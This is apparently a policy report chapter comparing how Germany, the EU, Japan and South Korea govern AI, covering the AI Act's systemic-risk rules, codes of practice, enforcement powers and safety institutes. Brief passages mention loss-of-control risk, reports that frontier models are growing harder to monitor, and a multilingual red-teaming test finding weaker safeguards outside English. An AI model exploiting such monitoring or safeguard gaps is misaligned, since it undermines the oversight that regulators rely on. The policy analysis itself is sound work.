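In November 1989 an administrative court in Kassel stopped the chemical company Hoechst from running a plant in Frankfurt that was to make human insulin with genetically modified bacteria. The judges held that nobody could license the plant because parliament had never passed a law permitting genetic engineering, and they did not find that it was dangerous. Parliament passed such a law in 1990, but Hoechst did not start production until 1998. Its American competitor Eli Lilly had been selling insulin made this way since 1982.

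Germany took the same legislative approach to human embryos. In 1990, the year Britain created an authority to license embryo research, the German parliament made such research a crime. Jasanoff argues that German doubts about air pollution, nuclear power and biotechnology have largely concerned how much assurance, certainty and clarity the state owes its citizens, which is why Germany tries to write laws without gaps.

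No statute can list every precaution, so German nuclear law required whatever precautions the "state of science and technology" made necessary. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld that wording in 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and ruled that citizens had to accept the small risk that remained. In Germany, a committee usually decides what the state of science is. The genetic engineering law of 1990 gave the Central Commission for Biological Safety ten scientists and five members from trade unions, workplace safety, industry, environmental protection and research funding. For product standards, the government relies on DIN, a private association that promised in a 1975 contract with the state to take account of the public interest.

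Angela Merkel used the same method after the Fukushima accident in 2011. She asked a 17-member ethics commission whether Germany should give up nuclear power. Its members included senior clergy, a trade union leader, the chairman of the chemical company BASF and the sociologist Ulrich Beck. The commission recommended closing the reactors within a decade, though Merkel had already shut the oldest ones.

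The reasoning of such a committee should also be *nachvollziehbar*, or retraceable. Jasanoff connects this ideal with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who looked for legitimacy in reasons that other people can accept. The German Ethics Council has since demanded that AI systems be transparent and *nachvollziehbar*, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. One weakness of the committee system is that it favours people who already belong to an organisation. In the 1970s, local opponents of nuclear power had no committee seats, so they occupied building sites.

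### Who supervises the largest models

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without being written into national law. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its articles regulate AI systems by use, banning a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and putting "high-risk" duties on systems for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of use. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of these models.

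Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual threshold elsewhere. A developer can contest the classification but must show from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also add a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and may change the threshold as training methods improve.

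Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, run evaluations that include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

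The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or what result should stop a release. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that would specify both. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the leaders of the safety chapter say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking. More than a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups commented. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

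A developer that signs the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out the risks it will examine and the level of risk it will not accept. It then tests the model, usually with some outside evaluators, and explains in a Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends both documents to the AI Office through an encrypted platform. The Office can question them, but the developer does not need its approval to launch.

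The Code also regulates developers' internal organisation. One commitment requires them to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Because developers found these terms unclear or were likely to, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the ordinary methods of legal interpretation to them and ends with a checklist. Lawyers are already interpreting the Code as they would a statute, although developers sign it voluntarily.

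Signing the code makes compliance easier to prove. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign are still bound by the law, and according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they should tell the AI Office how they intend to comply by other means.

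The Office had no formal powers to enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a developer at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office may also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code, and ranks its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

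The Office has started by asking questions. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the period before August as very cooperative. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically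 harder to monitor.

These powers depend on what the Office can find out for itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. The AI Office could ban a model but largely relies on the company for information about it, whereas the British institute can test a model thoroughly but has no power to act on the results.

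The documents give officials reasoning they can retrace, which suits the German ideal better than a test score alone would. But developers submit them to the Office in confidence, and the Code requires developers to publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce risk. A German citizen could therefore follow only part of the argument for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

The EU also has two kinds of advisory body: a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum that represents different interests. In November the Forum's members elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company. The Forum is closer to the German idea of a committee, but only the Panel can send the Commission the formal alert that may lead it to classify a model as a systemic risk.

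### Standards and the 2026 delay

Developers may rely on the Code of Practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the EU's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the law unless the authorities show otherwise. It may use another method, but then it must prove that the method is good enough.

The Commission requests these standards, and private organisations write them. For AI, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies, including DIN. The national bodies nominate experts, mostly from companies, to a joint committee. The experts agree on a draft, the national bodies collect public comments and vote, and the Commission then decides whether to list the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. Only the listing creates the presumption. The EU adopted this division of work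 in 1985. It closely resembles the German one, in which the legislator states the aim and a committee fills in the technical content.

Standardisation proved slow for AI. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by April 2025 on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, but they missed the deadline. It's much harder to agree on a test for whether software that ranks job applicants respects fundamental rights than on a test for whether a plug fits, and many of the people who know most about discrimination lack the resources to spend years in standards meetings. Without the standards, companies faced duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 with no recognised way to show that they had met them.

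In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It wanted to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties because standards were missing and national authorities were being appointed slowly. Under its proposal, the duties would start once the standards were ready, or on a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun.

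The day before the Commission published its proposal, the German and French governments jointly called for a 12-month postponement. Sensitive uses received a 16-month postponement instead.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed, partly because the Code had already given developers a way to comply. Appointed experts finished the Code in under a year, while the standards committees had still not finished after more than two. The comparison is a little unfair to the committees, because the Code applies to a small group of large developers with their own safety teams, whereas the standards must work for thousands of companies, from hospital suppliers to banks. Still, the prediction that German-style committees would settle the technical content has so far failed for frontier models, though at European level, where Germany could not decide the matter alone.

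### What is left to Berlin

Member states were due to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but Germany was almost a year late. The Bundestag passed the implementing law, the KI-MIG, in June 2026, and it came into force on 29 July.

In Germany, the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates electricity, telecommunications and the post, is the main market surveillance authority for AI. The agency calls the arrangement "hybrid" because existing regulators keep the sectors they know (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). For example, financial supervisors oversee AI in banking, and state media authorities oversee it in the media. The agency also runs a complaints office and a test environment where small companies can try out new systems under supervision.

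The law applies only to AI systems, so a German official concerned about a frontier model itself has to go through the Commission. The government had little choice about passing some kind of law, and its draft, printed by the Bundestag, described implementation as compulsory. The draft estimated the agency's extra costs at about €6.2 million a year.

The German tradition is easiest to see in the details that Berlin could decide. The final text, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), assigns 25 kinds of financial business to the financial supervisor, including a scheme that insures company pensions. A coordination centre in the agency must involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the federal states "appropriately, transparently and regularly". Another Bundestag paper shows that the government must also consult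 consumer groups, unions and employers when it evaluates the law.

Under the law, however, the agency needs the finance ministry's consent to act if it suspects that a federal tax office is using AI unlawfully. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. The coordination centre is also weak. eco (2026), the association of the German internet industry, complained that it cannot give instructions to the other authorities. Bodies that can only persuade are a common compromise in Germany, which divides power between the federation and 16 states.

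A separate chamber inside the agency supervises AI systems used by police, border authorities and courts. It consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents, takes no instructions and reports to parliament every year. Its design puts independence ahead of representation, so even the part of AI oversight that Germany designed itself does not follow a single model for choosing committee members.

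Germany has had a small, provisional AI safety institute since the summer of 2026. The National Security Council approved it on 8 June, more than two years after Germany promised at the Seoul summit to support such institutes, and the government announced its start in Berlin on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" body that draws on the capacity of the Federal Network Agency and the Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity authority. It will evaluate models and advise the government, but it has no regulatory powers. The government has not yet settled its legal form, full remit or permanent site.

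Pralle and colleagues see a problem in the borrowing. Both parent agencies can punish companies, and a developer may fear that information it shares voluntarily with the institute will reach the Federal Network Agency, which could then ask the Commission to open a case. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings. The British committee wanted a separate regulator for a similar reason, but the problem is more awkward in Germany because the regulator helps to run the institute.

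Pay is another difficulty because federal rules normally stop publicly funded bodies from paying more than a ministry would. Pralle and colleagues therefore propose a state-owned limited company with an exemption. They put the British institute's annual budget at £66 million, and German proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million.

The plan for the institute is close to the British model and seems to have been prompted by events in the spring, when Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model after warning that the model could find unknown flaws in operating systems. The German government at first had no access to it, according to *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, a report by the news agency dpa carried by Newswav. Germany wanted its own experts because it had found that it depended on other people's. The competition over the site is the most traditionally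 German part of the story. Saarland offered to pay the rent for a time, Bavaria lobbied for Munich, and members of parliament spoke in favour of Dresden and Darmstadt. The ministries chose Berlin, but only for the first phase.

### The autumn of 2023

The hard case for the theory of national styles came before any of these bodies existed. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put binding duties on the developers of foundation models, then the term for general-purpose models. In November, during the final negotiations, Germany, France and Italy objected. Reuters reported on a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, but they could be added later if developers repeatedly broke the codes. The governments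 argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI, and that the law should regulate those applications.

This is nearly the opposite of what Germany's earlier record would suggest. German courts had once stopped an insulin plant because no statute covered the technology, but the government was now proposing to leave another powerful technology without a statute. Its reasoning had also changed. Germany's 1990 law regulated genetic engineering as a technique, whatever the product, whereas in 2023 its digital minister, Volker Wissing, wanted to regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself.

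Industrial interest explains the position better than administrative tradition does, because the three countries have quite different traditions, which are unlikely to have led them all to the same paper. Germany had a candidate for a national AI champion in Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that announced more than $500 million in funding that same month, with Bosch and SAP among its backers. France had Mistral, which a former French digital minister was advising. Both companies feared rules that American rivals could more easily afford to comply with.

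Germany's treatment of social media also supports the economic explanation. In 2017 it passed a law that threatened large social networks with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove unlawful posts quickly. The companies most affected were American, and Germany had no serious competitor to protect. One comparison cannot settle the matter, particularly as a Social Democrat wrote that law and Wissing belonged to the market-liberal Free Democrats.

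The economic explanation also has a weakness. Germany has far more companies that use AI than companies that build large models. A machine builder in Stuttgart that puts an American model into its products would benefit if the model's developer had to test and document it, because otherwise the builder has to answer for faults it cannot see. If the German government had accurately weighed the interests of the whole economy, it might have supported the Parliament. It seems to have given most weight to the few companies it hoped would become large.

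The proposal for "mandatory self-regulation" keeps part of the older German style. Germany has often let industry regulate itself under state supervision. Since 2003 it has done so for the protection of children on the internet, where recognised industry bodies judge content and the authorities step in if those bodies fail. But German committees normally also include unions and critics, and a code that developers wrote for themselves would have left them out.

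Negotiators settled the dispute in December 2023. The Act imposed binding duties, set the 10^25 threshold and provided for a code of practice. Germany got the code it wanted, but independent experts wrote it and the Commission can fine developers that break the Act. Germany voted for the compromise in February 2024. The pressure to close this gap came mainly from the Parliament, so the result is not evidence that Germany demanded complete legislation.

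The German government has since changed, but its view of AI law has stayed much the same. A speech to parliament on the AI Act, published by the federal government (Bundesregierung), described AI as perhaps the country's greatest opportunity and cited a German company that found its first customer in the United States because the legal framework there was quicker. In a resolution on the implementing law, the Bundestag welcomed the aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy.

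The government changed which part of the Act it wanted to soften, apparently following its industry. In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to software that helps companies and public offices use AI. When the government called for a delay in 2025, it asked for relief from the high-risk rules, which worry German manufacturers, but not from the rules for general-purpose models.

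## Japan: guidance and voluntary cooperation under a promotion law

Japan's AI Promotion Act, adopted in May 2025, directs companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for those that don't. Germany had wanted a similar approach in 2023, leaving frontier developers to codes of conduct, but failed to persuade the EU. Japan's approach follows an older pattern in which ministries steered industry through informal requests and companies mostly complied. By November 2026, however, the government was drafting penalties, partly because some companies had not cooperated with its inquiries.

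### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

These informal requests are usually called administrative guidance. The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the practice famous abroad with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of the trade and industry ministry that oversaw Japan's post-war growth.

In 1965 the ministry asked steelmakers to cut production during a recession. Sumitomo Metals thought its quota unfair and refused. The ministry threatened to use a separate power, its control over imports, to limit the company's supply of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave way.

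Such leverage explains only part of the compliance. Officials and managers dealt with each other for decades, and many officials took jobs in the industry when they retired. A company that refused one request could expect officials to be less helpful when it next wanted a licence. Trade associations passed requests on to their members, so rivals and banks also noticed a refusal. These pressures require both sides to expect to meet again and the company to have something to lose at home, but they don't require a peculiarly Japanese respect for authority.

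In *Authority without Power* (1991), the legal scholar John Haley argued that Japanese ministries had wide responsibilities but few means of coercion, so they bargained and asked for what companies were prepared to give. If he is right, high compliance mainly shows that officials chose requests companies would accept.

Guidance failed badly at Minamata, a southern town where methylmercury in a chemical plant's waste water caused a crippling nerve disease, which doctors reported in 1956. In 1959 the ministry told the plant's owner, Chisso, to move its outflow and treat its waste sooner, but did not use its legal powers to stop the discharge. Chisso installed equipment that did not remove the methylmercury and went on polluting the bay until 1968. In 2004 the Supreme Court held the state liable for not using these powers.

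Court rulings and legislation have since reduced the ministries' leverage. The city of Musashino, in western Tokyo, once refused to supply water to a builder who had ignored its guidance, and in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the mayor's conviction. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 states that compliance with guidance is voluntary and forbids officials to treat anyone worse for refusing.

A foreign AI developer has fewer reasons to comply with Japanese government guidance than Sumitomo had. OpenAI, for example, opened its Tokyo office only in 2024, and no Japanese ministry controls any of its supplies.

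### The bill that became a promotion law

Japan's communications ministry published guidelines for AI research in 2017 and for AI use in 2019, and the economy ministry, METI, added governance guidelines in 2022. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that only these two ministries had any expertise in AI, and that this expertise was limited. Civil servants usually stay for life, so few arrive with technical knowledge. In April 2024 the ministries merged their guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business.

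For a few months that year, Japan seemed to be heading for binding rules. In February, a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. A Cabinet Office white paper in May also recommended rules for large foundation models. According to the same CSIS paper, the party was acting more to avoid criticism for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world than to reduce risks in Japan. At the time, both the EU and the United States seemed likely to regulate.

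A Cabinet Office study group then considered the question in the second half of 2024 and concluded instead that regulation should be confined to matters where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), a news agency report on the group's conclusions, adds that the group wanted a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information. The group had therefore seen the problem with foreign developers from the start, but proposed only a right to request information.

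The public had four weeks to comment on the draft interim report. Individuals sent 4,217 of the 4,557 comments, according to the organisers' count in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). The government published the final version on 4 February 2025, twelve days after the consultation closed.

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who used to work on digital governance at METI, gives several reasons for the change of direction in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. AI risks were complex, and nobody could yet assess advanced models well. Donald Trump had returned to office and repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI. The Liberal Democrats had lost their majority in October 2024, which made ambitious laws hard to pass. Habuka considers the result consistent with Japan's established approach, but most of the causes he lists are events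 and foreign pressure, which could have produced a light law even in a country with no tradition of guidance.

The report also rejected regulating only the largest models and held that any future rules should be based on actual risks, not model size. Soon afterwards, members of parliament complained that answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, described the disputed Senkaku Islands as Chinese. The prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, replied that the planned law would follow the old method, letting the government issue administrative guidance first and take stronger measures if that was not enough.

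### What the Act asks for

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. It is a "basic law", a type of Japanese statute that sets principles and responsibilities and leaves the detail to later plans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the law gives each part of society a role. Research institutes should train people and spread their results, companies should use AI to become more efficient, and citizens should learn more about the technology.

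Article 7 covers companies that develop, provide or use AI in their business. According to the official summary in the Cabinet Office's slides, *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), these companies "must cooperate" with government measures. FPF describes the duty as a non-binding obligation to make reasonable efforts, which is common in Japanese statutes. The wording matters little in practice because a company that does nothing faces no penalty. The Act has no compute threshold and does not require developers to test a model, announce it or report an accident.

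Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI research and use, and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Japanese newspapers expected the government to name companies responsible for serious infringements, and FPF thinks that could be a strong deterrent in a business culture that prizes reputation. That may be true for a Japanese bank, but being named in Japan would matter less to a developer whose customers are mostly in other countries.

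The Act did change the government itself by creating an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to, with an expert panel to advise it. 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要* (2025) shows that professors, lawyers, and executives from Sony, NEC and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI attended the panel's first meeting. Nobody from a trade union or consumer group attended, whereas a German committee would have included a union.

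In December 2025 the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan under the Act. Its four aims were to use AI, build it, make it more trustworthy and work alongside it. Haggard and McKinney, two American policy advisers, note in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (2026) that the plan also committed the government to a larger AI Safety Institute. They expect the practical detail to come from ministry guidance. By June 2026 officials were already consulting on a new draft. 新経済連盟, a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that it had less than a week to respond, and that the government had handled an earlier set of AI guidelines in much the same way. Large companies with a seat on the panel would have known more in advance, so ministries cooperate more closely with some companies than with others.

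### Checklists, guides and tests in Japanese

Companies turn to the AI Guidelines for Business for practical advice on responsible conduct. The guidelines give separate advice to developers, providers and business users on subjects such as safety, fairness, privacy and transparency. Each company decides which parts apply and keeps its own record. Much of the advice overlaps with what the EU requires for high-risk systems, but ignoring the Japanese guidelines does not in itself break any law, as Habuka explains in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*.

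Most of the evidence in this system is therefore what companies say about themselves. The same is true of the G7's Hiroshima Process, in which developers answer a common questionnaire about their safety practices. These accounts can be honest and useful, but a reader in Tokyo usually can't tell whether a company is as careful as its reports suggest.

The ministries are revising the risk section of the guidelines. A working group met three times between August and October 2026, and the organisers withheld their papers each time, according to a report in the online newspaper 日本時事新聞, *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Habuka had asked the government in 2025 to stop holding closed discussions of this kind.

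The AI Safety Institute could supply more independent evidence. Japan announced it a month after the Bletchley summit and opened it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute first produced guides. One lists what testers should examine in a safety evaluation, such as toxic output, false information, privacy and robustness. A companion guide explains red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Both appeared in September 2024, and companies can use them without giving the institute access to their models.

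The institute has also tested models with its foreign counterparts. In June 2025 the institutes published the results of an exercise, led by Singapore, that tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Japanese. Safeguards were on average somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and people had to check the grades an AI model gave the answers. Neither model was at the frontier by then, but the exercise examined how well safeguards work in other languages. A British or American laboratory might neglect that question because nearly all the science of evaluating models has been in English, as Haggard and McKinney point out.

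The institute's findings on the most capable models are harder to judge. Haggard and McKinney wrote in August 2026 that the institute "now conducts frontier model evaluations", but they named no model and no result. Its July 2025 vision paper emphasised methods for certifying AI systems and checking data quality, with a focus on healthcare and robotics. Those priorities suit a country with a large robotics industry and an ageing population, but the government would not learn from such work whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a Japanese company's network.

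### The case for agile governance

METI calls its approach agile governance. The idea is that AI changes faster than parliaments can legislate, so a detailed law would soon be out of date. Government and companies should instead agree on goals, try ways of reaching them, check the results and adjust. Habuka reads the Act as such a cycle, in which the Basic Plan sets the direction, companies and researchers act on it, officials use Article 16 to investigate what goes wrong, and the government then revises its plan, its guidelines or the law.

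In this account, the authorities step in when AI causes harm that existing law forbids, such as a privacy violation. The EU can punish a company for skipping a required procedure even if nobody was hurt. Habuka argues that the Japanese approach supports innovation, and that the government has also removed old rules that stood in the way of AI. By May 2025 it had revised about 98 per cent of the 8,162 such rules it had identified, which included requirements for a human to inspect something by eye.

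The argument is strongest for harms that are frequent and small enough to learn from. If a company's chatbot gives bad advice, someone complains, officials investigate and the guidelines improve. The argument is much weaker for a harm that might happen once and be enormous, such as an attack with a biological weapon, because officials would learn from it only after the damage was done. At Minamata, too, officials were still checking and adjusting while the discharge went on.

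*Norms in New Technological Domains* defends Japan's preference for guidelines on cultural grounds, attributing it mainly to the public's lack of anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), which it traces to religion and popular culture. However, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) gives as one reason for the Act that many people in Japan are uneasy about AI. Both could be true, since someone can worry about fraud without worrying about extinction. But a lasting cultural attitude cannot explain why the governing party proposed binding rules in early 2024 and the government dropped them within a year.

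The paper is more convincing on the limits of guidelines. It argues that they work in Japan because most Japanese businesses accept such norms as part of their relationship with the government. Companies outside that relationship have little reason to follow them. Guidelines also often do not reach small companies, and malicious people ignore them. Habuka had foreseen a related difficulty in early 2025. If the government collected information from companies voluntarily, the public might criticise companies for what they disclosed, while those that refused to answer would escape attention.

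### Penalties for refusing to answer

On 28 October 2026 a Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the Act. It had three academics, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation. Members complained that Article 16 worked only in part, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The analysis of cases under Article 16 begins once someone's rights have been harmed, so officials may be unable to demand a report when harm is only likely. Members also noted that no law covered the development and testing of models.

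On 18 November the group circulated an outline of its conclusions. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) quotes the group as admitting that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The outline would replace requests with duties, but only for AI capable enough to play a central part in a cyberattack, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, or serious disruption through unexpected behaviour.

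| | Act of 2025 | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | All that develop, provide or use AI in their business | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan, wherever they are based |
| Safety measures | Voluntary, with guidelines | A legal duty |
| Reports to the government | On request, voluntary | After serious harm, and whenever the government demands them |
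| If officials are dissatisfied | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order |
| Penalty | None | For breaking a reporting duty or an order |

The outline keeps much of the old method. The group rejected direct punishment for developing or using AI badly and proposed what it called indirect penalties. A developer with poor safeguards would face a fine only if it ignored officials who told it to improve them. Everyone else, including companies that build another firm's model into their own products, would probably stay under existing laws and guidelines.

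The group had heard from six companies a week earlier. Anthropic told it that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Anthropic also wanted one evaluation and one report to count in every country. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases of serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, which builds Japanese language models for the SoftBank group, objected to any rule that did not reach foreign services, because the burden would then fall on companies in Japan. The outline met several of these requests. It would cover foreign providers, protect trade secrets and align the rules with those of other countries.

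A government panel set out the main points of a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) links the bill to a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and suggests that officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Ministers want to submit the bill to the Diet soon. According to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026), officials could inspect companies with inadequate safeguards, companies that defied an order could pay up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could go to prison for up to a year.

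Those maximum penalties match the ones in Japan's data protection law for defying an order, so the drafters seem to have borrowed a familiar Japanese pattern of recommendation, order and penalty. The fine is tiny compared with the EU's maximum, and a prison sentence is hard to enforce against an executive in California. The legal duty to answer may matter more than the penalties, since a large company's lawyers will usually insist on complying. The group has not yet decided how to measure whether a model is capable enough to be covered, and at least one member doubted that compute alone would be an adequate measure.

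### Scarcity and habit

Japan had strong economic reasons for a light law. Its private investment in AI was low, ranking twelfth in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. In his lecture slides *AIの現状と課題* (2025), Watanabe blames the lag in development partly on too little money and talent, a shortage of Japanese training data and national caution, and thinks Japan will struggle to compete on scale. In *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), Cabinet Office officials present AI as a remedy for a shrinking workforce and flat wages. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about a fifth in thirty years.

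Japan's wish for investment and its habit of regulating through guidance could each explain the 2025 Act, so the Act is not evidence for one over the other. The smartphone law that Japan passed in 2024 is a better test. It forbids Apple and Google to block rival app stores and payment systems on their phones, with charges of up to 20 per cent of the relevant sales in Japan for violations. Japanese app developers stood to gain from it. Despite its habit of guidance, Japan wrote strict rules for foreign companies when domestic ones would benefit, which favours the economic explanation.

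That explanation accounts less well for the change of course in 2026. Japan still wants investment and still has few frontier developers of its own. In the same weeks, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had another council looking for rules to relax so that more companies would use AI (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*). Yet the government decided that it needed information from the companies whose models Japan uses. Britain depends on the same companies, and its business secretary gave that dependence as a reason not to legislate.

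Repeated dealings, reputation and leverage explain the change better, because all three are weaker with a foreign developer. On that view, the prediction was right about how Japan would write its rules but wrong about how many companies would comply. Nobody outside the government knows which companies refused to cooperate, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. If they were American or Chinese, guidance failed where the theory expects it to, but if some were Japanese, the old relationship between ministries and industry is weaker than the theory assumes.

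## South Korea: a comprehensive statute with light enforcement

South Korea already has the kind of binding law that Japan began drafting in autumn 2026. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts safety duties on the operators of the most powerful AI systems. But the ministry in charge has promised to fine almost nobody for at least a year, and the maximum fine is about $20,000. Older research on Korean nuclear power offers one explanation for the law's wide duties and small penalties.

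### Atoms for development

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares how the United States and South Korea developed and regulated nuclear power. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, and promised to contain it. South Korean leaders presented the same technology as a way to build the nation, an idea Jasanoff and Kim call "atoms for development". As a result, the two countries responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of anti-nuclear protest.

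Jasanoff and Kim explained the contrast with a new concept, the sociotechnical imaginary, which means a shared picture of the society that a nation could and should build through science and technology. Such a picture can steer public money and influence whose objections count. South Korea's became part of the constitution in 1972, when the military ruler Park Chung Hee issued an authoritarian constitution and added an article calling on the state to promote science and technology for the sake of the economy.

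It also affected what an accident would cost the industry. In 1975 Korean law limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, then about $6.2 million. The government had raised the limit to 50 billion won by 2001, still far below the American total of about $10 billion. The state tended to respond to public objections with persuasion and money. In 1992, after protests over a planned waste site on Anmyeon Island, it set up a foundation to calm fears about nuclear safety. Later it offered a subsidy of $300 million and a further $8.5 million a year to whichever region accepted the waste.

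Lee, Hwang and Lee (2018) argue in *The Production of a National Riskscape and Its Fractures* that South Korea's development-minded state managed the physical risks of nuclear power while it pursued growth. They criticise scholars for assuming that the state could treat nuclear power as free of risk and insulated from society.

The prediction for AI is clearest in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, the research proposal behind the 2009 study. In it, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling listed the main political and social risk that each country saw in its science policy. The risk was "lawless innovation" for Germany, over-regulation and terrorism for the United States, and "falling behind" for South Korea. They expected Korean bureaucrats, politicians and companies to make policy together, with elite experts lending it authority. Their example was Hwang Woo-suk, a cloning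 scientist who fabricated results. After he was exposed, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the technology to produce cloned human embryos.

The three researchers called these observations preliminary and planned to test them. They wrote them down in about 2007, so they could not have fitted the description to the AI policy. If the proposal applies to AI, we would expect the government to treat the technology as a national project, fear delay at least as much as accidents, and keep costs to developers low.

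### Promotion and regulation in one statute

The National Assembly passed the Act with support from both main parties in December 2024, the same month it impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The government of his successor, Lee Jae-myung, wrote the enforcement decree, which contains most of the detail.

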